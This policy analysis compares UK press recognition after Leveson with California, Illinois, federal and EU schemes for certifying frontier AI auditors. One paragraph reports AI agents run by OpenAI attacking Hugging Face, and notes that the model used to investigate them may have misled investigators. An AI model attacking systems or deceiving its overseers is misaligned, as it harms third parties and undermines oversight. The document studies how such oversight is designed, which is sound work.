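# Could a state-recognised independent body certify frontier AI auditors? The evidence from UK press regulation after Leveson

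## How recognition works and where AI auditors would fit

Recognition is a way for a government to back a watchdog without running it. The government sets up a separate body, the recogniser, whose only job is to decide whether a watchdog meets published criteria, review that decision every few years, and withdraw approval if the watchdog no longer meets them. The recogniser does not itself regulate anyone in the industry. Britain set up a scheme of this kind for newspapers in 2013.

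Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, could come under a similar system. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) describes governments as deciding whether to audit advanced AI with their own staff, support private auditors, or do both. Wherever private auditors do part of the work, somebody has to decide which of them are competent and independent of the companies they check. A recogniser could help make that decision at arm's length from ministers. The companies might refuse to take part, as most of Britain's big newspaper groups did.

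### Phone hacking and the Press Complaints Commission

During the 2000s, journalists at the *News of the World*, a Sunday tabloid, intercepted people's voicemail messages to find stories. When the scale of this phone hacking came out in 2011, the paper closed and the government appointed a judge, Lord Justice Leveson, to hold a public inquiry into press standards. He reported in November 2012.

Newspapers already had a watchdog, the Press Complaints Commission (PCC), which dated from the early 1990s and was funded by the industry. The Leveson Inquiry's *Conclusions and Recommendations for Future Regulation of the Press* found that the PCC had never acted as a regulator of standards. It mediated complaints one at a time, and when the two sides settled, it did not record whether the newspaper had broken the industry's code, so nobody could tell how often breaches happened. The industry's funding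 body helped choose the chair, and serving editors sat on the commission. The PCC investigated phone hacking but later had to abandon its conclusions. Northern & Shell, which published the Express titles, had withdrawn from the PCC entirely.

*Techniques of Regulation*, another chapter of the Leveson Inquiry's report, helps explain why a voluntary club of this sort was likely to struggle. Voluntary standards tend to hold where bad conduct hurts the members' own customers. Travel agents will police a shared quality mark because one bad holiday makes the mark worth less to all of them. When reporters at the *News of the World* hacked a phone, they harmed the victim but not the readers who bought the paper, and editors could point to continuing sales as proof that the public was content. Stein and colleagues see a similar problem in advanced AI, whose developers may cause severe harm to third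 parties who never agreed to bear it.

### The press chain, link by link

Leveson wanted the industry to try self-regulation again, this time under inspection. The new body would be "established and organised by the industry", with an independent board that included no serving editors. It would hear complaints, investigate serious failures, order corrections and fine members up to 1% of turnover, capped at £1 million. It would also offer cheap arbitration to people with legal claims against a newspaper. It could not stop publication, and membership would be voluntary.

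Publishers needed a reason to join a regulator, and the most substantial one the Leveson Inquiry could find was better treatment in court, chiefly over legal costs, for publishers whose regulator gave claimants an alternative to suing. Judges would need to know which regulators qualified, since any group of publishers can call its regulator independent. Leveson therefore recommended that the law set out the requirements and that a recognition body test each applicant against them, review the successful ones after two years, and then review them every three years. The Media Standards Trust, a charity that had put a similar idea to the inquiry, stressed that these checks would cover process and leave editorial content alone. The checks come closest to content in requiring the regulator's code to deal with subjects such as privacy and accuracy, but the regulator decides what the code requires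 on them.

Under the scheme that followed, the state created the Press Recognition Panel (PRP) by Royal Charter, a formal instrument issued in the monarch's name. The PRP tests would-be regulators against 29 criteria, and those that pass become Approved Regulators. By its own account, the PRP "cannot tell any press organisation, publisher or regulator what to do"; its only sanction is to withdraw recognition. Impress is the only Approved Regulator. It won recognition in 2016 and has kept it through three reviews since, according to the PRP's *Call for information on the effectiveness and future direction of press regulation* (2025).

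Publishers come last in the chain, and they can choose whether to join a recognised regulator. The Press Recognition Panel acknowledged in its *PRP statement on the Government’s Media Green Paper* (2026) that most major publishers were still outside the recognised system in June 2026. Most large publishers belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which has never sought recognition.

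Each body in this chain oversees only the one directly below it. A reader with a complaint about an Impress member takes it first to the publisher and then to Impress. The PRP does not decide the complaint, though it could withdraw Impress's recognition if Impress repeatedly handled complaints badly.

### What an AI auditor does

An AI auditor is an outside organisation that checks a developer's claims or tests its models, using access that the public does not have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of a frontier AI audit, in which a third party verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Verifying means confirming a particular claim, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model.

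A model evaluation is narrower than an audit. It measures what a model does under test, such as how often it helps with a request to break into a computer network, and a developer can run one without outsiders. An audit may include such tests, but it covers the whole company, including which unreleased models staff use internally, who could copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and how managers decide that a release is safe enough. Brundage and colleagues warn that a rigorous test of one component can still give the wrong picture of the company's risk.

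Paperwork can mislead in the same way. The Leveson Inquiry found that the formal governance arrangements at the *News of the World* were effectively the same as those at its sister titles and similar to the best it had seen anywhere, so an auditor who read only the rule book would have passed the newspaper.

Private auditors may not do all of this work. Stein and colleagues divide AI audits into those of governance, of security and of the model itself. They propose that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need inside access, and that a private market under public oversight handle most of the rest. Their evidence comes from nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in industries such as aviation and finance. They looked at who does the auditing and under what conditions but did not measure how well the audits worked, so their proposed division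 is a reasoned guess. If it is right, a recognition scheme for private auditors would cover only part of this work.

Product certification is different again. An aviation authority certifies an aircraft's design as airworthy, and the design then stays much the same for years. AI systems change within weeks as developers retrain them and alter the surrounding software, so Brundage and colleagues want an audit's findings to lapse automatically once their underlying assumptions no longer hold.

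A certifier of AI auditors assesses the auditors, so a developer that hires a certified one has not obtained a certificate that its model is safe. The auditor's certificate also does not show how thorough a particular audit was, for which Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest level matches the best practice of early 2026, and they considered the top two not yet feasible.

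### Two ways to fit AI into the chain

In the simpler arrangement, the recogniser would approve AI auditors directly. Auditors would have the role that Impress has in press regulation, and developers would have the role of the newspapers. Stein and colleagues found a precedent in American telecommunications, where private auditors collect and assess evidence on the security of radio devices, and public bodies assess only the auditors.

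The analogy between press regulators and AI auditors is weaker than it first appears. Impress has standing powers over its members, whereas an auditor is contracted to give an opinion. The Leveson Inquiry allowed for more than one approved regulator but said it would regard that outcome as a failure by the industry. A market in audits needs several auditors, which means a developer can seek out the most lenient. The recogniser would also have to judge each applicant's technical skill, a very different task from the governance checks Leveson envisaged.

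In the alternative, the recogniser approves a certifier, the certifier approves auditors, and the auditors audit developers. This reduces the recogniser's work to something like the PRP's. It would have one or a few applicants and would mostly assess appointments, money and procedure. The certifier, which can employ specialists, would make the technical judgements.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a body similar to this certifier, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. The proposed body would set standards, evaluate auditors against them, and fine auditors or revoke their credentials. The government would give final approval to the standards, with no recogniser between it and the body.

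| Position in the chain | UK press | AI, auditors recognised directly | AI, certifier recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the recogniser | The state | The state | The state |
| Recogniser | PRP | A new or existing arm's-length body | A new or existing arm's-length body |
| Recognised body | Approved Regulator (Impress) | AI auditors | Certifier |
| Next link down | Publishers | Frontier developers | AI auditors |
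| Last link | None | None | Frontier developers |

Adding a certifier gives the scheme one more way to fail for lack of participants. In all three versions, someone must first want recognition enough to apply for it. After that, the press scheme can fail if publishers do not join, and direct recognition of auditors can fail if developers do not hire the recognised auditors. A scheme with a certifier can fail if auditors do not seek certification or if developers do not hire the certified auditors.

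These refusals would reinforce each other. An auditor has little reason to pay for a credential that no client asks for, and a developer can then truthfully say that there are too few certified auditors. The developer's refusal matters most, but the certifier has no power over developers, because it can discipline only the auditors it certifies.

### Capture, non-participation and the two tests

An oversight body is captured when ministers, its funders or those it oversees control its judgement. Industry capture usually works through appointments and committee seats, as it did at the PCC. An AI scheme with a certifier could be captured by two industries, because the certifier oversees auditors, who are paid by developers. Brundage and colleagues name both industries as sources of capture and want people from outside them to have significant representation on the oversight body's board.

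Funders exert control through the budget. The press industry funded its own regulator, but the Leveson Inquiry treated funding as a separate problem from industry influence. The newspapers' plan for replacing the PCC gave an industry funding body sole discretion over the new regulator's income, and Leveson thought that a regulator without a secure budget risked being "held to ransom". An AI certifier that depended on one philanthropist's grant would face the same risk, even if it took no money from developers.

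Ministers can also influence a recogniser through appointments. Leveson's first choice as recogniser was Ofcom, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator. The Media Standards Trust supported most of his plan but objected to this part because a minister appoints Ofcom's chair.

Non-participation occurs when firms lawfully stay outside a voluntary scheme that was meant to cover them. How much harm this does is debatable. The Leveson Inquiry held that a system should not count as effective if it left out any significant news publisher. Leveson nonetheless wanted membership to be voluntary, and he admitted that the incentives he proposed might not bring everyone in. He said the government should be ready to consider a backstop, a reserve power to regulate the holdouts directly, but he did not recommend one.

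Brundage and colleagues treat coverage as a matter of degree. Auditing still has some benefits when only some developers take part, but the careful firms then bear the burden while the public stays exposed to the least careful. Leveson's stricter view seems the better guide for frontier AI, because so few companies build the leading models that even one staying out leaves a large gap in coverage.

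Leveson judged that the press industry's own plan failed on "independence and inclusiveness", both of which he called absolutely essential. Each design choice in an AI scheme can be tested against both. A choice meets the independence test if it does not let developers, auditors, funders or ministers steer the judgement of the recogniser, the certifier or the auditor. It meets the inclusiveness test if every significant frontier developer joins the scheme, or at least has a strong reason to.

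A body can do well on independent assessment but badly on membership, or the reverse. Impress has passed three reviews of its independence and effectiveness, but the big newspapers have not joined it. Most of them belong to IPSO, which, as the Press Recognition Panel points out, nobody has independently assessed against the charter's criteria.

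## The laws that now decide who may audit frontier AI

The American laws and bills on AI auditing do not provide for a recogniser. Where anyone vouches for auditors, a government department does it directly. California passed two laws in 2026 under which a state agency will register AI auditors and designate some as experts, but developers do not have to hire any of them. Illinois passed a law the same year that requires the largest developers to commission an annual audit, but its audit provisions let developers choose the auditor. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would combine compulsory audits with federal licences for auditors, but it had not reached the House floor by mid-September 2026.

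### Regulatory markets

The idea of private AI overseers with government licences goes back to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which builds on their 2019 paper, they argued that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and revise them fast enough. They did not trust companies to regulate themselves either.

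Under their scheme, a government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private firms as regulators if their methods can deliver those outcomes. AI companies must buy oversight from a licensed firm of their choice. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any firm that falls short.

Competition between the private regulators should produce better and cheaper methods. It also gives them a reason to be lenient, since their customers are the companies they oversee. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing the licence to deter this. The government licenses the regulators itself, so the scheme has no equivalent of the Press Recognition Panel.

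A regulatory market needs a government both to license auditors and to require companies to hire one. Companies can ignore licensed auditors if nothing requires them to hire one, and they can choose the most lenient auditor if auditors don't need a licence. California has enacted something like the licensing, and Illinois something like the requirement to hire.

### California designates auditors but does not require audits

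Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law makes the Government Operations Agency, a state body that answers to the governor, responsible for choosing auditors. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), calls these auditors independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency designates them as having "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the methods for doing so. The law covers AI systems in general, so an IVO need not specialise in frontier models.

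By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish what applicants have to submit, the criteria for judging them, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the tests they plan to use. The agency can revoke a designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. Each IVO must also report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes relevant to its independence.

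The deadline in the statute applies only to the rules, although TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) described the law as requiring the state to certify IVOs by January 2028. The legislature set no date for the first designation, so the agency could meet its deadline without approving any auditors.

The agency must convene working groups on those rules that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The groups only advise, and people who build frontier models know things about testing them that state officials do not. But developers could still influence the standards for their own auditors through these groups.

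SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. A developer that commissions an audit gets little legal advantage. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can treat an audit to the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive. Legislators deleted a stronger liability benefit before the bill passed.

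An earlier version of the bill would have created a specialist body, the California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, to write standards for audits and criteria for designating IVOs, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The commission's job would have been narrower than the Government Operations Agency's, and in that respect closer to the Press Recognition Panel's. But it would have sat inside a state agency and set the audit standards, which a recogniser leaves to others.

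California enacted a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. It requires the agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must pay an annual fee, supply information about themselves and print their registration number on advertisements. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's Attorney General.

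Registration is a weaker credential than designation. The official digest of AB 1405 lists rules of conduct but no test of skill, so registration will show that an auditor has accepted those rules and can lose its right to trade by breaking them. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of the audit, but the enacted version only bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit.

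The register may also leave out much of the work that matters for frontier AI. SB 813 uses the same term, "covered AI audit", and defines it as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If that definition also applies to the register, a laboratory that tests whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon might not have to register, because it measures the model's abilities rather than the company's compliance.

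California gives developers few legal reasons to buy either kind of audit. Its main frontier AI law, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The think tank CSIS reports in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) that legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before the bill passed. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used one.

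For now, a developer and an outside investigator can settle the terms of an inquiry between themselves. After AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the evaluation group METR investigated. TNW reported that the work took six days and used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR used an OpenAI model to read more than 70,000 messages between some 1,200 agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. Under SB 813, an IVO in METR's position would have to satisfy the state that it managed such conflicts, but OpenAI would remain free to choose an investigator that was not an IVO.

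### Illinois requires audits but does not certify auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act made Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Neither California's frontier law nor New York's requires them (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). New York's original bill included an audit requirement, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. A Michigan bill would require audits but is a long way from passing.

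The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to retain an independent third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because the financial test is revenue, a laboratory with billions from investors but few sales would not be covered.

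The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's main section. That section requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models before releasing them, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. This audit is narrower than the one Brundage and colleagues describe, in which the auditor also evaluates the developer's systems against outside standards. Under the Act, a developer could follow an undemanding framework and still receive a clean report.

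Under the audit provisions, no official approves, licenses or registers auditors. The developer picks its auditor and decides whether it meets the law's requirements. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result.

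If a developer picks a poor auditor, Illinois can act only afterwards. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A court might therefore be the first public body to consider whether an auditor was competent, perhaps a year or more after the audit. The court would have little to judge the auditor against, because the Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase that has a settled meaning in financial auditing but not yet in frontier AI.

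State officials may also struggle to tell a searching audit from a superficial one, because they may see only a redacted report. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors good access, including to unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes, although the developer can make them read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Officials receive a copy of the audit report from the developer, which may first remove trade secrets and anything that would compromise cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The report must name the people who did the audit and explain their methods, which helps officials judge it.

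The texts confirm that California certifies auditors but leaves audits voluntary, while Illinois requires audits and has no certification for auditors. Illinois does much better on inclusiveness, one of the two tests taken from Leveson, because no company above its thresholds can decline an audit. California does more for independence, the other test, because someone other than the developer will judge whether an auditor is free of its client's control.

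The two laws could support each other. A developer that needs an audit in Illinois might hire an IVO designated in California and offer the designation as proof of competence. California's agency must, where practicable, align its criteria with existing auditing standards and accept reports written to meet similar requirements elsewhere. However, California's rules are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so many developers may choose their first auditors before any IVO exists. California's register also might not apply to Illinois audits, because they test compliance with Illinois law.

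Both laws face federal opposition. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous.

### The FRONTIER Act would join the two

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors from both parties. The bill combines licensed auditors with compulsory audits, but only for the biggest companies.

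The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by revenue and by spending on AI over the previous three years. A "large" frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. The audit terms are much like those in Illinois, and the auditor would not need a licence. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would need the same annual audit and also continuing assessment by a licensed IVO.

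An IVO would have a much harder task than an Illinois auditor. It would have to judge whether the developer's framework, management and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. There is no established method for weighing a model's benefits against a small chance of such an event, so two competent IVOs could reach different answers about the same company.

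The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not soften or bury a report before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems. The IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the fixes were adequate, and the developer would have to include that opinion in a report to the government. If the IVO concluded that new information undermined an earlier finding, it would have to file a supplementary report within seven days.

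An IVO could not stop a model's release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. A very large developer that failed to retain an IVO or refused it access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. British newspapers faced no such penalty for staying outside the recognised system.

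An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would license IVOs. Expert panels could advise on granting and revoking licences. Before issuing a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for assessing developers. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to fall short, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to act on its advice. These decisions require judgements about AI safety that are far more technical than anything the Press Recognition Panel decides about Impress.

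The licensing rules would be due 180 days after the bill became law, but the duty to retain an IVO would have no fixed start date. It would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO with capacity to take on a client. If the Under Secretary licensed no IVO, very large developers would never have to retain one. Similarly, the costs incentive meant to draw British newspapers into the recognised system depended on a minister bringing it into force, and no minister did.

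Auditors would have a strong reason to apply for a licence, because a licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms would otherwise risk making such an assessment. But the immunity would also remove one of the ordinary pressures on an auditor to be careful, and the main remaining pressure would be the threat of losing the licence.

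The bill grew out of a wider discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that it would also write existing federal AI programmes into law.

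Its most contentious provision was a three-year block on state laws about AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

The July bill is much narrower. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft and focused on audits and transparency reports. It keeps the six-month interval as the minimum for IVO reports on very large developers. Instead of a freeze, the audit sections would let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and sue developers for violations. According to Ripon Advance, the sponsors' summary still presents the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

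If Congress passed the bill, Illinois could let developers choose to follow it instead of the state's own requirements. The Illinois law allows the state to designate a federal law for this purpose if its rules on audits and incident reporting are equivalent or stricter. The bill is not close to passing. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September 2026. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

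### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but they may do this themselves. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models is a voluntary document that sets out how companies can meet their duties under the Act. CSIS reports that companies that sign the code must use third-party evaluators unless their model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find adequate experts.

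A certifier could help regulators police the exception for a lack of experts. When nobody keeps a list of competent evaluators, a company that would prefer not to have an evaluator can easily report that it looked and found nobody suitable. If a trusted body published such a list, regulators could check that claim. Even with its exceptions, companies argued that the requirement went further than the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that they should not "grade their own homework".

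The EU also has an official panel of outside experts, the AI Act's scientific panel, which began on 1 June 2026 with 60 members, at least 80% of them from the EU or closely associated European states. According to TNW, the panel can issue an alert when a model poses a concrete risk at European level, and an alert activates the European Commission's investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. These powers let the panel prompt an investigation, but they don't cover approving the evaluators whom developers hire.

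The EU has gone further in making audits compulsory. Its Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to be audited independently, a precedent that Cooley mentions alongside the Illinois law.

No British law requires frontier developers to undergo audits. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025, where "assurance" means checking AI systems and vouching for them. The department planned to bring together interested organisations to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as groundwork for certifying individual practitioners. The American measures instead approve organisations, which suits frontier audits better because those audits need a team with secure facilities.

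The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on AI that includes independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Britain therefore has no immediate plan to legislate for an AI equivalent of its press recognition scheme.

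### Who vouches for the auditor

None of the American designs places an arm's-length body between the government and the auditor. In California, an agency under the governor will choose the IVOs. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official appointed by a political appointee would license them. Both arrangements leave auditors much closer to politicians than Ofcom would have been as press recogniser, and the Media Standards Trust objected even to Ofcom having that role.

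The FRONTIER Act includes one outside check, an annual report by the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office and does not answer to the president. The report would cover how many IVOs hold licences, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the AI industry. It would not have to cover their independence from the Commerce Department.

Political control matters more in the federal bill than in California, because the countdown to the duty to hire an IVO would begin only when the first licence is granted. CSIS says the administration has consistently favoured deregulation, although its concern about frontier models grew after Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026. An Under Secretary opposed to audits could stall the scheme by finding every applicant inadequate. The bill would also let the Under Secretary order extra assessments at any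 time to check findings or monitor significant changes in risk. That power could be used to punish a particular developer.

The existing laws would need to be amended before a recogniser could take over the licensing decision. SB 813 defines an IVO as an AI auditor, so it gives California's agency no clear power to recognise a certifier and let that body choose the auditors. Illinois would have the simplest change to make, because it already requires audits and legislators could add a requirement that the auditor hold a credential from a recognised certifier.

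| Measure | Who recognises | Who is recognised | Are audits compulsory? | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | IVOs | No | Designation rules due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Government Operations Agency (registration only) | Anyone selling covered AI audits | No | Register and ban on unregistered auditors by 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody; the developer chooses | Nobody | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | From 1 January 2028 |
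| FRONTIER Act, large developers (proposed) | Nobody; the developer chooses | Nobody | Yes, every year | One year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (proposed) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | IVOs | Yes, with reports at least every six months | One year after the first IVO with capacity gets a licence |
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody; the developer chooses | Nobody | For signatories, with two exceptions | In operation |
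| UK assurance roadmap | Undecided | Individual practitioners, eventually | No | No date set |

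## Setting up the recognising body and the dispute over its legitimacy

A government that wants a recogniser must first decide whether to create one by ordinary statute, give the job to an existing agency, or look for a legal form that ministers cannot easily control. British politicians argued about this for most of a year after Leveson reported. They settled on a Royal Charter, partly because they hoped publishers would accept it, but most of the big publishers did not.

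### Why Leveson suggested Ofcom

The Leveson Inquiry wanted an Act of Parliament to set up the recognition process. It expected that checking regulators would be mostly technical, but foresaw that the recogniser might have to turn down a regulator that nearly all publishers supported, and that newspapers would then attack the decision.

A new body seemed too weak to act as recogniser. It would start with no experience and have little to do between reviews, and Leveson thought it would be very vulnerable to hostile press campaigns. He also considered Parliament. In Ireland, the parliament approves a minister's order recognising the press council, but British publishers would probably have seen such an arrangement as government interference, and Leveson disliked the idea of newspapers negotiating their regulator's terms with the government. Judges had the necessary authority, but a recogniser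 needs to question an applicant and discuss possible changes with it, and the courts had no satisfactory way of doing that.

Ofcom already approved industry-run regulators in other fields, and the law required it to consider whether self-regulation could do the job before it stepped in. Because Ofcom also regulates broadcast content, some people were uneasy about giving it any role in newspapers, but Leveson saw this as a problem of presentation. His second choice was an independent Recognition Commissioner, supported by Ofcom's staff but free of its board. The courts could review decisions made by either.

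Leveson was right that a single-purpose recogniser would have little to do, since the Press Recognition Panel has only Impress to review. An AI recogniser that dealt with a single certifier would also have little to do, which is a reason to house it inside an existing body. A recogniser that approved AI auditors directly would have more regular work and could more easily justify its own staff.

### The choice of a Royal Charter

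David Cameron, the Prime Minister, objected both to a press statute and to a role for Ofcom, which he considered powerful enough already. In *Prime Minister's statement on Leveson* (March 2013), he told the House of Commons that a voluntary scheme works only if the industry takes part, and that detailed legislation might drive publishers away. He also objected in principle to legislating, which he called "crossing the rubicon", because he thought an Act would make it easier for later politicians to impose obligations on the press.

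Some politicians, including some from Labour, suggested that judges act as recognisers. Inforrm (2012), a media law blog, pointed out that this would still involve the state. Critics had rejected Ofcom partly because a statute created it, but a statute also created the commission that selects judges. Any recogniser whose decisions carry legal weight will have some link to the state, so a designer has to ask how much control that link gives ministers.

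A Royal Charter alone gives ministers more control than an Act does. The monarch grants and amends charters on the advice of the Privy Council, which in practice means a few ministers, and Parliament need not vote. A post on Inforrm (2013) quoted the Culture Secretary's warning that, without further protection, "a very small group of ministers" could change the Charter without any debate. The three main parties therefore added a parliamentary lock and rules to keep politicians and editors off the board.

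### Appointments and the two-thirds lock

The *Royal Charter on Self-Regulation of the Press* (2013) gives ministers no say in who sits on the recogniser's board, which has a chair and four to eight other members. The Commissioner for Public Appointments, who normally checks that ministers fill public posts fairly, chose an independent committee. That committee appointed the chair and then, with the chair, picked the other members.

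The board now fills its own vacancies. Before a new appointment takes effect, the Commissioner must confirm in writing that the process was fair, open and based on merit. Members serve for five years and can be reappointed for up to three more years. Only the board can dismiss a member, by a two-thirds vote and on the ground that the member is unwilling, unable or unfit to do the job.

The Charter bars the following people from the board:

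- anyone who is or has ever been an editor of a relevant publication;
- publishers and anyone else involved in publishing news in the United Kingdom;
- ministers and members of the Commons, the devolved legislatures or the European Parliament;
- members of the House of Lords who have had an official party affiliation in the past five years.

The Charter bars former editors from the board but allows former MPs, so the Media Standards Trust slightly overstated the rule when it claimed, in a post on Inforrm (2013), that the Charter excludes all politicians from the panel. The rules for staff are stricter, and exclude civil servants as well as former MPs and peers.

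This procedure was slow. The Queen granted the Charter on 30 October 2013. According to Inforrm's *Royal Charter Press Recognition Panel to begin on 3 November 2014* (2014), the board did not have enough members to begin work until 3 November 2014, when five members joined the chair, the barrister David Wolfe. By then most large publishers had set up IPSO. Another Inforrm post alleged that newspaper executives had tried to "strong-arm" the Commissioner who began the appointments. The post came from the publishers' opponents, but the pressure it alleged was the kind Leveson had feared.

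Changing the Charter is harder than changing an ordinary law. At least two-thirds of those voting in each House of Parliament must approve the change, and then every member of the board must agree to it, whoever proposed it. For matters within the Scottish Parliament's powers, the two-thirds vote takes place there instead. The UK government's *Draft Royal Charter* (2013), dated 14 March, required the board's unanimous agreement only for changes the board itself proposed. Abolishing the panel requires two-thirds majorities in both Houses and in the Scottish Parliament, but not the board's consent.

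An ordinary Act supports this lock. *Part 6 Miscellaneous and general* of the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 contains section 96, which stops ministers from recommending a change to certain charters until Parliament has approved it in the way the charter requires. The section covers any body that a Royal Charter establishes after 1 March 2013 "with functions relating to the carrying on of an industry", and does not mention newspapers. If a British government created an AI recogniser by charter and included a two-thirds rule, section 96 would probably protect that rule without new legislation.

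The lock is weaker than its supporters claimed. The same Inforrm post that quoted the Culture Secretary said the lock put the Charter "beyond the reach of a future government wishing to meddle". But Parliament can repeal section 96 by a simple majority, like any other provision of an ordinary Act. After that, only the Charter's own wording would restrict ministers who wanted to rewrite it. Section 96 also protects only Parliament's vote, so the board's veto has no statutory support even now. The lock would force a hostile government to act openly and would delay it, but could not stop a majority determined to change the Charter.

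### The publishers' rival charter

Publishers proposed their own charter. The Press Standards Board of Finance (PressBoF), the company through which the industry had funded the PCC, petitioned the Privy Council on 30 April 2013. InPublishing's *Press applies to High Court for Judicial Review* (2013) reports the industry's statement that it had also asked for an independent "Recognition Panel". The two sides therefore agreed that a chartered body should inspect press regulators but disagreed about who should control it.

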